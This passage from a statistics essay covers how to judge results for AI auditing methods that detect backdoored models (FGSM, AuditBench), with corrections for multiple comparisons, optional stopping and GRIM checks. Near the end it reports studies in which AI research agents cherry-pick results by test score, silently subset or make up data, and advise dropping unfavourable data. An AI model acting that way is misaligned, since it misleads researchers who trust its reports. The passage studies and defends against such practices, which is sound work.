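| 50 | 0.001 | 14 | 37 |

Holm's procedure is less strict and equally safe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 14, the next by 13 and so on, and stops at the first product that is not below 0.05. Suppose that *m* of the 14 results come from guessing. When the procedure reaches the first of them, all *m* are still on the list, so it multiplies that p-value by at least *m*. It can therefore count a guessing result as better than chance only if at least one of the *m* p-values is below 0.05 / *m*, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

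The table applies both corrections to round 1, again assuming 50 pairs for Gaussian noising. If a Holm product is smaller than the one before it, the table repeats the earlier value, as is usual.

| Result | Correct | Uncorrected p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, trucks only (four versions) | 50 of 50 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹³ | below 10⁻¹³ |
| FGSM, all categories, blue channel | 42 of 50 | 0.0000006 | 0.000008 | 0.000006 |
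| FGSM, all categories, all channels | 41 of 50 | 0.000003 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |
| FGSM, all categories, red channel | 41 of 50 | 0.000003 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |
| FGSM, all categories, green channel | 40 of 50 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| Integrated gradients | 11 of 15 | 0.059 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian noising, all categories | 29 of 50 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Crosscoder | 9 of 15 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
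| Gaussian noising, trucks only | 27 of 50 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, ablation | 8 of 15 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| MELBO | 21 or 22 of 50 | 0.90 or 0.84 | 1 | 1 |

All eight FGSM results survive easily. Integrated gradients did not pass even before the correction, and a correction can only raise a p-value.

The number of attempts is uncertain, but that hardly matters for FGSM. To have a 5% chance of seeing 41 out of 50 by luck, the blue team would have had to try about 18,000 independent guessing methods. This calculation is a useful check whenever nobody recorded how many versions a team tried.

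Confidence intervals need a similar adjustment. To have 95% confidence that all 14 intervals contain their true accuracies, each needs a confidence level of about 99.6%, which is the fourteenth root of 0.95 (the Šidák correction). This widens the Wilson interval for 41 out of 50 from 69–90% to 62–93%, and the one for 11 out of 15 from 48–89% to 37–93%.

In a Bayesian analysis, the number of methods tried affects the prior probability that each one works. The Bayes factor for integrated gradients was 2.9 to 1 in favour of a real effect. Someone who expected beforehand that only one of the 14 results would reflect a working method would give integrated gradients an 18% chance of working.

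### A permutation test on the largest score

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections adjust as much for 14 nearly identical variants as for 14 unrelated methods. A permutation test can take the similarity into account, but it requires every method's verdict on every pair.

If the experimenters decided the order of each pair by coin toss, every possible answer key was equally likely. The test scores every method's verdicts against each possible key and records the highest score. For 15 pairs there are 32,768 keys, which a computer can check in moments. The p-value is the share of keys for which the highest score is at least as high as the highest score in the actual experiment. Two methods that always agree get the same score under every key, so including the second doesn't change the p-value.

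Suppose a method gets 12 of 15 pairs right. The team also tried two variants, which each got 11 because they changed one correct verdict to a wrong one, on different pairs. The p-value for 12 out of 15 is 0.018, and the Bonferroni correction for three methods raises it to 0.053, just above the 0.05 threshold. In the permutation test, at least one of the three methods gets 12 or more right under 1,226 of the 32,768 possible answer keys, so the p-value is 0.037.

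If the methods ran on different numbers of pairs, their scores are not comparable, so the experimenters should use each method's p-value instead and record the smallest one under each key. After the best method passes, they can remove it and repeat the test on the rest, much as in Holm's procedure.

Nobody can run this test on round 1 without the pair-by-pair verdicts, but its p-value can't be lower than the uncorrected one or higher than the Bonferroni one. It is therefore at least 0.059 for integrated gradients and at most 0.00004 for 41 out of 50. If the four versions of FGSM with perfect scores ran on the same pairs, they must have given identical verdicts, so they would count as a single method in the test.

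### Advice for small samples

Arawjo simulated eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, with 3 to 20 language models or prompts tested on the same items. The simulations compare the models or prompts with each other, not with a fixed chance level. The Bonferroni correction is too strict for such comparisons because the results are strongly correlated and the number of comparisons grows quickly. For example, eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests.

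For fewer than 30 items, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's that uses the logical links between comparisons. Suppose a team compares methods A, B and C. If A and B differ in accuracy, C can't match both, so at most one of the other two pairs can be equally accurate. Shaffer's procedure therefore multiplies the second-smallest p-value by 1, while Holm's multiplies it by 2. Tests against a fixed chance level have no such links, because one method's accuracy implies nothing about another's, so Holm's procedure is the natural equivalent for them.

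For 30 items or more, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples the data and tests the differences in order, starting with the largest. It has more power, but it can produce too many false positives when results are very lopsided. If any method has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo goes back to Shaffer's procedure for all comparisons. This exception would apply to FGSM because its scores are perfect. Another resampling procedure, Westfall-Young, produced at least one false positive in 6.9% of simulated experiments with 50 right-or-wrong items, instead of the intended 5%.

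### How much choosing the best inflates scores in practice

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this inflation on 2,047 public datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. One experiment trained random forests, a type of classifier whose training involves chance, on the same data with different random seeds. Reporting the best of 5 seeds instead of the average added 0.012 to the AUC. The best of 10 added 0.016 and the best of 100 added 0.026, so the gain grew slowly with the number of attempts. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model every time.

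The size of the effect depends on the set-up. In another of Roth's experiments, the gain from ten seeds was 0.045. It also depends heavily on the amount of data. When Roth drew smaller samples from the larger datasets, choosing the best seed added 0.137 at 50 rows, 0.059 at 2,000 and 0.005 at 10,000. Most audit experiments have sample sizes at the small end of this range.

Some of the gain from choosing the best performer is real. With 100,000 rows, where luck plays little part, picking the best of several differently configured classifiers still added 0.035, which Roth attributes to genuine differences between algorithms.

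In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) re-examined their own finding that Orcetra, their program that searches automatically for a good machine-learning model, beat two established rivals on 57.1% of 513 datasets. Orcetra had scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best score, while its rivals used the test data only once. It had also run well past its time limit. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and re-ran 143 of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer differed significantly from either rival. Choosing on the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest.

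They had expected a larger effect from the choice. A standard formula puts the inflation from choosing the best of *K* candidates at up to about

*σ* × √(2 ln *K*),

where *σ* is the standard error of one candidate's accuracy. For their experiment this came to 1.30 percentage points, but the measured inflation was 0.27. The main reason is that all the candidates used the same test rows. A lucky draw of easy rows raises every score together and gives no candidate an advantage, so only the differences between candidates leave room for luck. On two thirds of the datasets, choosing on the test data gained nothing at all, because separate validation data led to an equally good choice.

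The same applies to auditing methods that run on the same pairs. For ten independent guessers on 15 pairs, the formula gives an average top score of 78%, but the true average is 70%. If every guesser agrees with every other on 90% of pairs, the average top score falls to about 59%. Trying ten small variants of one method is therefore much less misleading than trying ten unrelated methods.

### The case against correcting, and confirmation trials

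Correction makes it harder to detect methods that work. With 15 pairs, a method with a true accuracy of 80% passes an uncorrected test 65% of the time. If it is one of 14 results and the Bonferroni correction is applied, it must get 14 of the 15 pairs right, which happens only 17% of the time. A team exploring new ideas could easily discard its best one. Correction also seems to put open teams at a disadvantage, since a team that reports all its failed attempts faces a stricter threshold than one that hides them.

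These are good reasons not to demand corrected significance during exploration. A team can explore freely, choose the most promising method however it likes, and then test that method once on confirmation trials, which are fresh trials not used to choose or tune it. Because the team tests only one method on these trials, its p-value needs no correction, however many versions came before. Its score also isn't inflated by having chosen the best performer.

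When the supply of models is limited, reserving some for confirmation trials can make it harder to detect a method that works. Suppose a team has 33 pairs and ten methods, one with a true accuracy of 80% and nine that guess independently. If the team tests all ten on all 33 pairs with the Bonferroni correction, a method needs 25 correct to pass, and the working one passes 80% of the time. If the team instead picks the top scorer on 15 pairs and tests it on the other 18, it picks the working method about 80% of the time, and that method then passes 87% of the time, for an overall success rate of 69%. Correction is therefore the better choice when the list of methods is short, complete and fixed in advance. When a team has kept adjusting its methods, nobody knows what number to correct for, and confirmation trials are safer.

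Before the confirmation test, the team should fix the method's code and settings, the number of trials and the score needed to pass. If the method fails and the team revises it, the revised version needs new trials. Integrated gradients would be a good candidate for such a test, because small image classifiers take little compute to train and 37 new pairs would give the method about an 80% chance of passing if its true accuracy is 70%.

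Roth built a similar check into the study of 2,047 datasets by using a code computed from each dataset's name to assign it to a discovery half or a confirmation half. The gain from choosing the best seed was 0.046 in the discovery half and 0.044 in the confirmation half.

### *AuditBench*'s development models

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing auditing tools. These models covered six behaviours, each planted once through documents and once through conversations, and all 12 had the weaker training against disclosure. Running the full agent for every design decision was too expensive, so the researchers used a language model to judge whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the behaviour. They compared 44 settings: nine strengths for each of two kinds of steering, 11 thresholds for filtering the features from sparse autoencoders, and 15 thresholds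 for a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions. They kept the best setting in each group.

The headline success rates include these 12 models, as the counts for individual behaviours show. The results for models that defer to users, one of the six development behaviours, are out of 64 runs, 16 on each of four models. Two of those four were development models.

The overlap can't explain the success of scaffolded text completion. None of the 28 models with the stronger training was a development model, and the published averages imply that the default agent succeeded in about 34% of runs on them. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 82.6% of runs on the 14 of those models that had learned from documents. Its lead across all 56 models also remains significant after correcting for the 12 tools tested. The p-value, which already allowed for related runs, rises from about 0.001 to about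 0.01.

The overlap matters more for the tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. These tools beat the default agent by an average of 6.7 points on the 14 document-trained models with the weaker training, but six of those were development models. A gain of about 16 points on those six and none on the other eight would give the same average.

The sparse autoencoder case study used a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. This model was also one of the 12, so the researchers had tuned the tool partly on the model they used to showcase it. The result (8 of 16 runs against 1 of 16) has a two-sided p-value of 0.015, which rises to 1 after correction for the 672 combinations of tool and model. On the same model, the corrected p-value is 0.005 for activation oracles (14 of 16) and 0.0006 for both scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion (15 of 16 each). The other case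 study, in which scaffolded user sampling exposed favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, used a behaviour that was not among the six.

Sheshadri and colleagues chart the success rate of every tool on every model, so other researchers can recalculate the averages using only the 44 models not used in development. A stricter recalculation would exclude all 24 models with the six behaviours used in development, because a tool tuned to reveal a behaviour in one model may also be better at revealing it in another. That would leave 32 models with eight behaviours.

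## Checking figures that rest on a chosen subset or a changed number of trials

A team that tests only one method can still inflate the method's score by deciding, after seeing results, which trials to count or when to stop. Correcting for the number of methods tried doesn't fix this, because the team tried only one.

### Reporting only the best classes

A method that guesses on five pairs for each of ten planted behaviours has a 27% chance of a perfect score on at least one behaviour. With only three pairs per behaviour, that chance rises to 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ = 74%. If that happens, the team could truthfully write that its method detected one kind of tampering with 100% accuracy.

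Readers who see only the successful behaviour can't apply the Bonferroni correction, because they don't know that ten behaviours were tested. The correction multiplies the p-value of 0.031 by ten, giving 0.31. After this correction, a perfect score on one of the ten behaviours is significant only if it comes from at least eight pairs.

Leaving out the worst classes has a similar effect. If the team reports only the five behaviours with the highest scores, a guesser's accuracy on those 25 pairs will average 66%. The team can easily find a reason afterwards for leaving out the others, for instance that the red team planted them too weakly.

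The same thing happens in A/B tests, where a company compares two versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helped staff analyse such tests. Some staff asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and in several sessions the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable readings. Its developers now check completed sessions for exclusions made after the fact and for searches across time periods.

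### Dropping trials

Integrated gradients got 11 of 15 pairs right in round 1, which has a p-value of 0.059. If the blue team had discarded one of the four wrong verdicts, the score would have been 11 of 14, with a p-value of 0.029. There is no sign that the team did this, but it would have brought the result below the usual threshold of 0.05. A team can nearly always find a reason to discard a failed trial, such as a badly trained model or two suspicion scores that were almost equal.

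The table shows how often a guesser can reach a p-value below 0.05 if the team starts with 15 pairs and may drop some of the wrong verdicts.

| Wrong verdicts the team may drop | Correct verdicts needed | Guessers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 15% |
| 4 | 9 | 30% |

The binomial test remains valid after trials are dropped if the rule for dropping them doesn't depend on the right answers. For example, a method may abstain whenever its two suspicion scores are closer than a cutoff that the team fixed in advance. A guesser would still get half of the remaining pairs right on average.

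If a method abstains on some pairs, a report should give both its accuracy on the pairs it judged and the accuracy expected over all pairs when the abstentions are settled by coin toss. Suppose a method abstains on 30 of 50 pairs and gets 18 of the other 20 right. It is 90% accurate when it gives a verdict, with a p-value of 0.0002. But an auditor who needed an answer for every pair, and tossed a coin for the 30 abstentions, would get only about 33 of the 50 right, or 66%.

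### Stopping when the score looks good

A team may also run one pair at a time, calculate the p-value after each, and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. A guesser passes after five pairs if all five verdicts are right, which happens 3.1% of the time. A guesser who doesn't pass then can next pass after eight pairs, with seven right. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight verdicts, five have seven right without having passed earlier, which adds 2.0%. Continuing the count gives the following rates.

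| Most pairs the team will run | Guessers that pass at some point |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 15 | 7.9% |
| 20 | 9.9% |
| 30 | 12.9% |
| 50 | 15.8% |

A guesser tested once, after 50 pairs, passes only 3.2% of the time. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reports similar figures for a two-sided test, 10.7% by 20 pairs and 17.1% by 50. With continuous measurements instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, the rate by 50 pairs is 32%, because the p-value can then fall below 0.05 at any point, whereas with a count of verdicts it can do so only at certain scores.

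A team that stops at the first significant result will stop at a score such as 5 of 5, 7 of 8, 9 of 11, 10 of 13, 12 of 16 or 13 of 18. An experiment can end at one of these scores for innocent reasons, but if a paper reports 10 correct out of 13, readers have reason to ask why it used 13 pairs.

Adding a few trials to a result that just missed significance is a milder version of the same practice. After 11 out of 15, one more correct verdict would give integrated gradients 12 out of 16 and a p-value of 0.038. A guesser that had reached 11 out of 15 would have a 50% chance of reaching significance on the next trial, and a 62.5% chance of doing so within three. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far.

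Looking at the results early is acceptable if the team plans it and uses a stricter p-value threshold. For an overall false positive rate of 5%, Ludbrook gives a threshold of 0.030 for two looks, 0.016 for five and 0.011 for ten. Some designs allow a look after every pair. Ludbrook used one to compare two liquids for keeping cut roses fresh, recording which rose in each matched pair lasted longer. The stopping boundary was fixed beforehand, and the trial crossed it after 11 pairs, when one liquid had won ten times. An audit in the pair format produces the same kind of data, so this design would suit a team that finds model pairs expensive.

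### Reversing a rule

If a team waits until it has seen the score to decide whether to reverse its method's verdicts, its reported accuracy can never be below 50%. A method that guesses at random would then have an average reported accuracy of 60% with 15 pairs and 69% with five.

Reversing the direction would raise MELBO's score from 43% to 57%, one point below the accuracy of Gaussian noising. Balappanawar and colleagues chose the original direction because a model that responds like a known clean one is more likely to be clean, and they kept it even though it scored badly.

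For FGSM, it is less clear which model the method picks, because the paper's formula and its worked example give opposite answers. The method got 41 of 50 pairs right under one reading and 9 under the other. Both readings give strong evidence against chance, because the two-sided p-value is only about 6 in a million, but anyone who wants to use the method on a new pair would need to know which reading is correct.

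Several small liberties together can greatly raise the chance that a guesser passes. If a team with 15 pairs can both reverse its rule and drop up to two wrong verdicts, a guesser passes 30% of the time instead of 1.8%. Simmons and colleagues found the same effect in simulated psychology experiments. Choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants, adjusting for gender and dropping an experimental condition each gave false positive rates between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together gave 61%.

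They also showed this with real participants. By choosing among analyses, they got a statistically significant result (p = 0.040) in which students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song.

### The 82% and the 100% for FGSM

The abstract of *Who's the Evil Twin?* reports "100% correct prediction, using hints" for methods based on adversarial attacks. In the results, FGSM has 100% accuracy when restricted to the "trucks" class and 82% "overall". Readers could easily think that the 100% comes from a subset of the trials behind the 82%, and would then have to ask whether the team had picked its best class.

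The appendix rules this out. The backdoor led to "truck" in every pair, so there was no separate class of truck pairs. "Trucks only" is a version of FGSM, and the team tested it on 50 pairs, like the other versions. The full version tries to push pictures from each of the ten categories towards each of the other nine, then adds up the results from all 90 combinations. The trucks-only version keeps the nine combinations that end in "truck". The backdoor mainly affects those nine, so the other 81 probably add mostly noise.

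If both versions ran on the same 50 pairs, the trucks-only version's lead of nine pairs is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.004 by McNemar's test). Even if the team had tried each of the ten categories as the only target and reported the best result, the corrected p-value for the perfect score would be about 1 in 100 trillion.

But the 100% comes from an easier test than the 82%, because the blue team had been told which wrong answer to look for. Auditors of real models seldom know this, so the 82% is the better guide for them, although it too applies only to this one kind of backdoor.

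Auditors without the hint might do better if they measured how easily FGSM pushes each model towards each of the ten categories separately, and named the model with the single most vulnerable category. This would keep the signal from "truck" apart from the noise of the other categories without telling the auditors which category matters. The team's models are public, so other researchers could test this, ideally on new pairs.

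When Balappanawar and colleagues examined the altered pictures, they saw no pattern resembling the red triangle, so neither score means that FGSM identified what was wrong with the models.

The paper's summary table also lists an accuracy of 1.00 for FGSM in round 2, but this is far weaker evidence than 50 correct verdicts out of 50. It appears to rest on a single pair, which a guesser would get right half the time. The 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 100% for one correct verdict out of one, compared with 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50. The table includes a note that the crosscoder and integrated gradients made fewer predictions than the other methods in round 1, but no such note for round 2, so the two perfect scores look equally strong.

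### The GRIM check

A reader can sometimes detect a missing or extra trial from the published percentage alone. Brown and Heathers (2016) devised this check in *The GRIM test* for averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Their example is a reported average of 5.19 from 28 people. That average is impossible because the answers must add up to a whole number, and a total of 145 gives 5.18 while 146 gives 5.21.

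For an accuracy, the check has three steps:

1. Multiply the reported accuracy by the number of trials.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide by the number of trials again and see whether the reported accuracy comes back.

With 50 pairs, every possible accuracy is an even percentage. MELBO's 43% fails this check because it would require 21.5 correct verdicts.

The team may have counted a tie as half a success, since 21 correct verdicts and one tie would give exactly 43%. But MELBO compares the models at seven strengths, and in the paper's example the verdict goes to whichever model comes out ahead at most of them, so a tie is possible only if the models score equally at one or more strengths. The team may instead have lost or excluded one pair, since 21 out of 49 is 42.9%, which rounds to 43%. It may also have averaged two runs or mistyped the figure. MELBO's score is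 consistent with guessing in all these cases, so the discrepancy matters mainly because it suggests that the account of the trials is incomplete.

The other round 1 figures pass the check, including all eight FGSM accuracies. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs for Gaussian noising, but the check narrows it down. Accuracies of 0.58 and 0.54 are impossible with 10 or 15 pairs, and the smallest number that allows both is 24. They also fit the 50 pairs assumed so far. With only 24 pairs, the better score would be 14 correct, and its p-value would rise from 0.16 to 0.27.

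Passing this check is weak evidence that a figure is right. With 50 pairs, about half of all whole percentages are possible, so a mistyped figure has roughly an even chance of passing. With 100 or more trials, every whole percentage is possible and the check is useless, but percentages given to one decimal place can be checked for any number of trials below 1,000. In *AuditBench*, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on two classes of 14 models each, with 16 runs per model. Both figures pass, because they match 194 and 185 successes out of 224. Fewer than a quarter of percentages with one decimal place are possible for 224 runs, so this check is stricter than the one with 50 pairs.

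Brown and Heathers tried the method on 260 psychology articles. Of the 71 they could check, 36 contained at least one impossible figure. They asked for the data behind the 21 more serious cases and obtained data or enough details for nine, all of which had reporting errors. Several concerned the number of participants. In one study, the researchers had excluded people from the analysis but still counted them in the reported total. In others, answers were missing or the stated sample size was wrong. Bad rounding caused impossible averages in only one of the data sets. An impossible percentage is therefore a good reason to ask how many trials there were, but it doesn't reveal the correct figure or show that anyone meant to mislead.

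### Selective reporting by AI research agents

Researchers increasingly leave experiments and their analysis to AI agents, which can try many versions of an analysis in minutes. An agent that chooses which results to report by their scores on the test data inflates the reported scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do this.

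For each of 20 research projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate results and ranked them by their scores on the training and validation data. At first, the test scores followed the same order. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before.

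| System | Candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

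Each percentage comes from 200 choices, ten for each project. The published p-values treat all 200 as independent, so they are too small. But even if each project counted only once, a change from 0 out of 20 to about 10 out of 20 would have a p-value of 0.0004, so the AI Scientist v2 clearly favoured high test scores.

Both systems also sometimes used only part of their data, or made up new data, without saying so in the finished paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its model on a subset of the data and reported 71% accuracy, although the data had so many wrong labels that accuracy should not have exceeded 70%.

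These problems are hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify which of 200 projects involved selecting results after the fact. Half of them did. Using the papers alone, the model classified 107 projects correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well 18% of the time. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 140 correctly.

The systems in that experiment are now old, but newer agents have the same weakness. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to correct for after seeing the data.

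As a remedy, Gunsilius and colleagues propose resetting the agent and rerunning it on many subsamples of the data, which would not work with people. If the agent chooses the same analysis twice as often on subsamples where that analysis looks favourable as it does on average, the reported p-value should be doubled. In their simulations, this brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method is proven only for large samples, so fresh confirmation trials are safer for an audit experiment with a few dozen pairs.

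Agents don't always select their results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents spend six days on questions from unpublished papers and then read their logs and code. Seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick, but the logs showed no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One expert reviewer still thought the results came from "post hoc choices". With only five runs, finding no cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. The instructions may also explain some of the difference, since asking for a compelling finding encourages selection.

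### What a report should state

Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers disclose their stopping rule, all their measures and conditions, and the results with and without any excluded data. They also asked for at least 20 observations per condition. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) called this the least important requirement. They described 20 as a "comically low threshold", too small a sample to show that men are heavier than women.

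The table adapts these rules to audit experiments and compares them with what Balappanawar and colleagues published about round 1.

| What to state | What they published for round 1 |
|---|---|
| Every trial run, for each method and version | 10, 15 or 50 pairs, depending on the passage, and no number for Gaussian noising |
| Counts as well as percentages | Counts for the crosscoder and integrated gradients, percentages for the rest |
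| Excluded trials and ties, and the score with them included | No information |
| Hints the auditors had when they produced each result | All the hints, and a table matching them to results |
| The rule for ending the experiment | No information |
| Which analyses the team fixed in advance | No information, though they describe several versions that they tried |

The table of hints has at least one gap. It lists no hint for the crosscoder's result, although the method relied on the output for "truck", the category that the fourth hint had pointed to.

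Teams usually show that they fixed their analysis in advance with a dated plan, but this proves little if the models already existed when the plan was written. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run an available language model as often as they like before registering a plan. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. Auditors can do the same by publishing their method, the number of pairs and the score needed to pass before the red team trains the models.

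An entry that reports all of this for a method tested on new pairs might read: "Correct on 28 of 37 pairs (76%; 95% interval 60% to 87%; one-sided p = 0.001). We fixed the method, its direction and the number of pairs before the red team trained the models. We excluded no pairs, and there were no ties. The auditors knew that one model in each pair had a backdoor, but did not know its trigger or target. This was the only method we tested on these pairs. The verdict for each pair is in the attached file."
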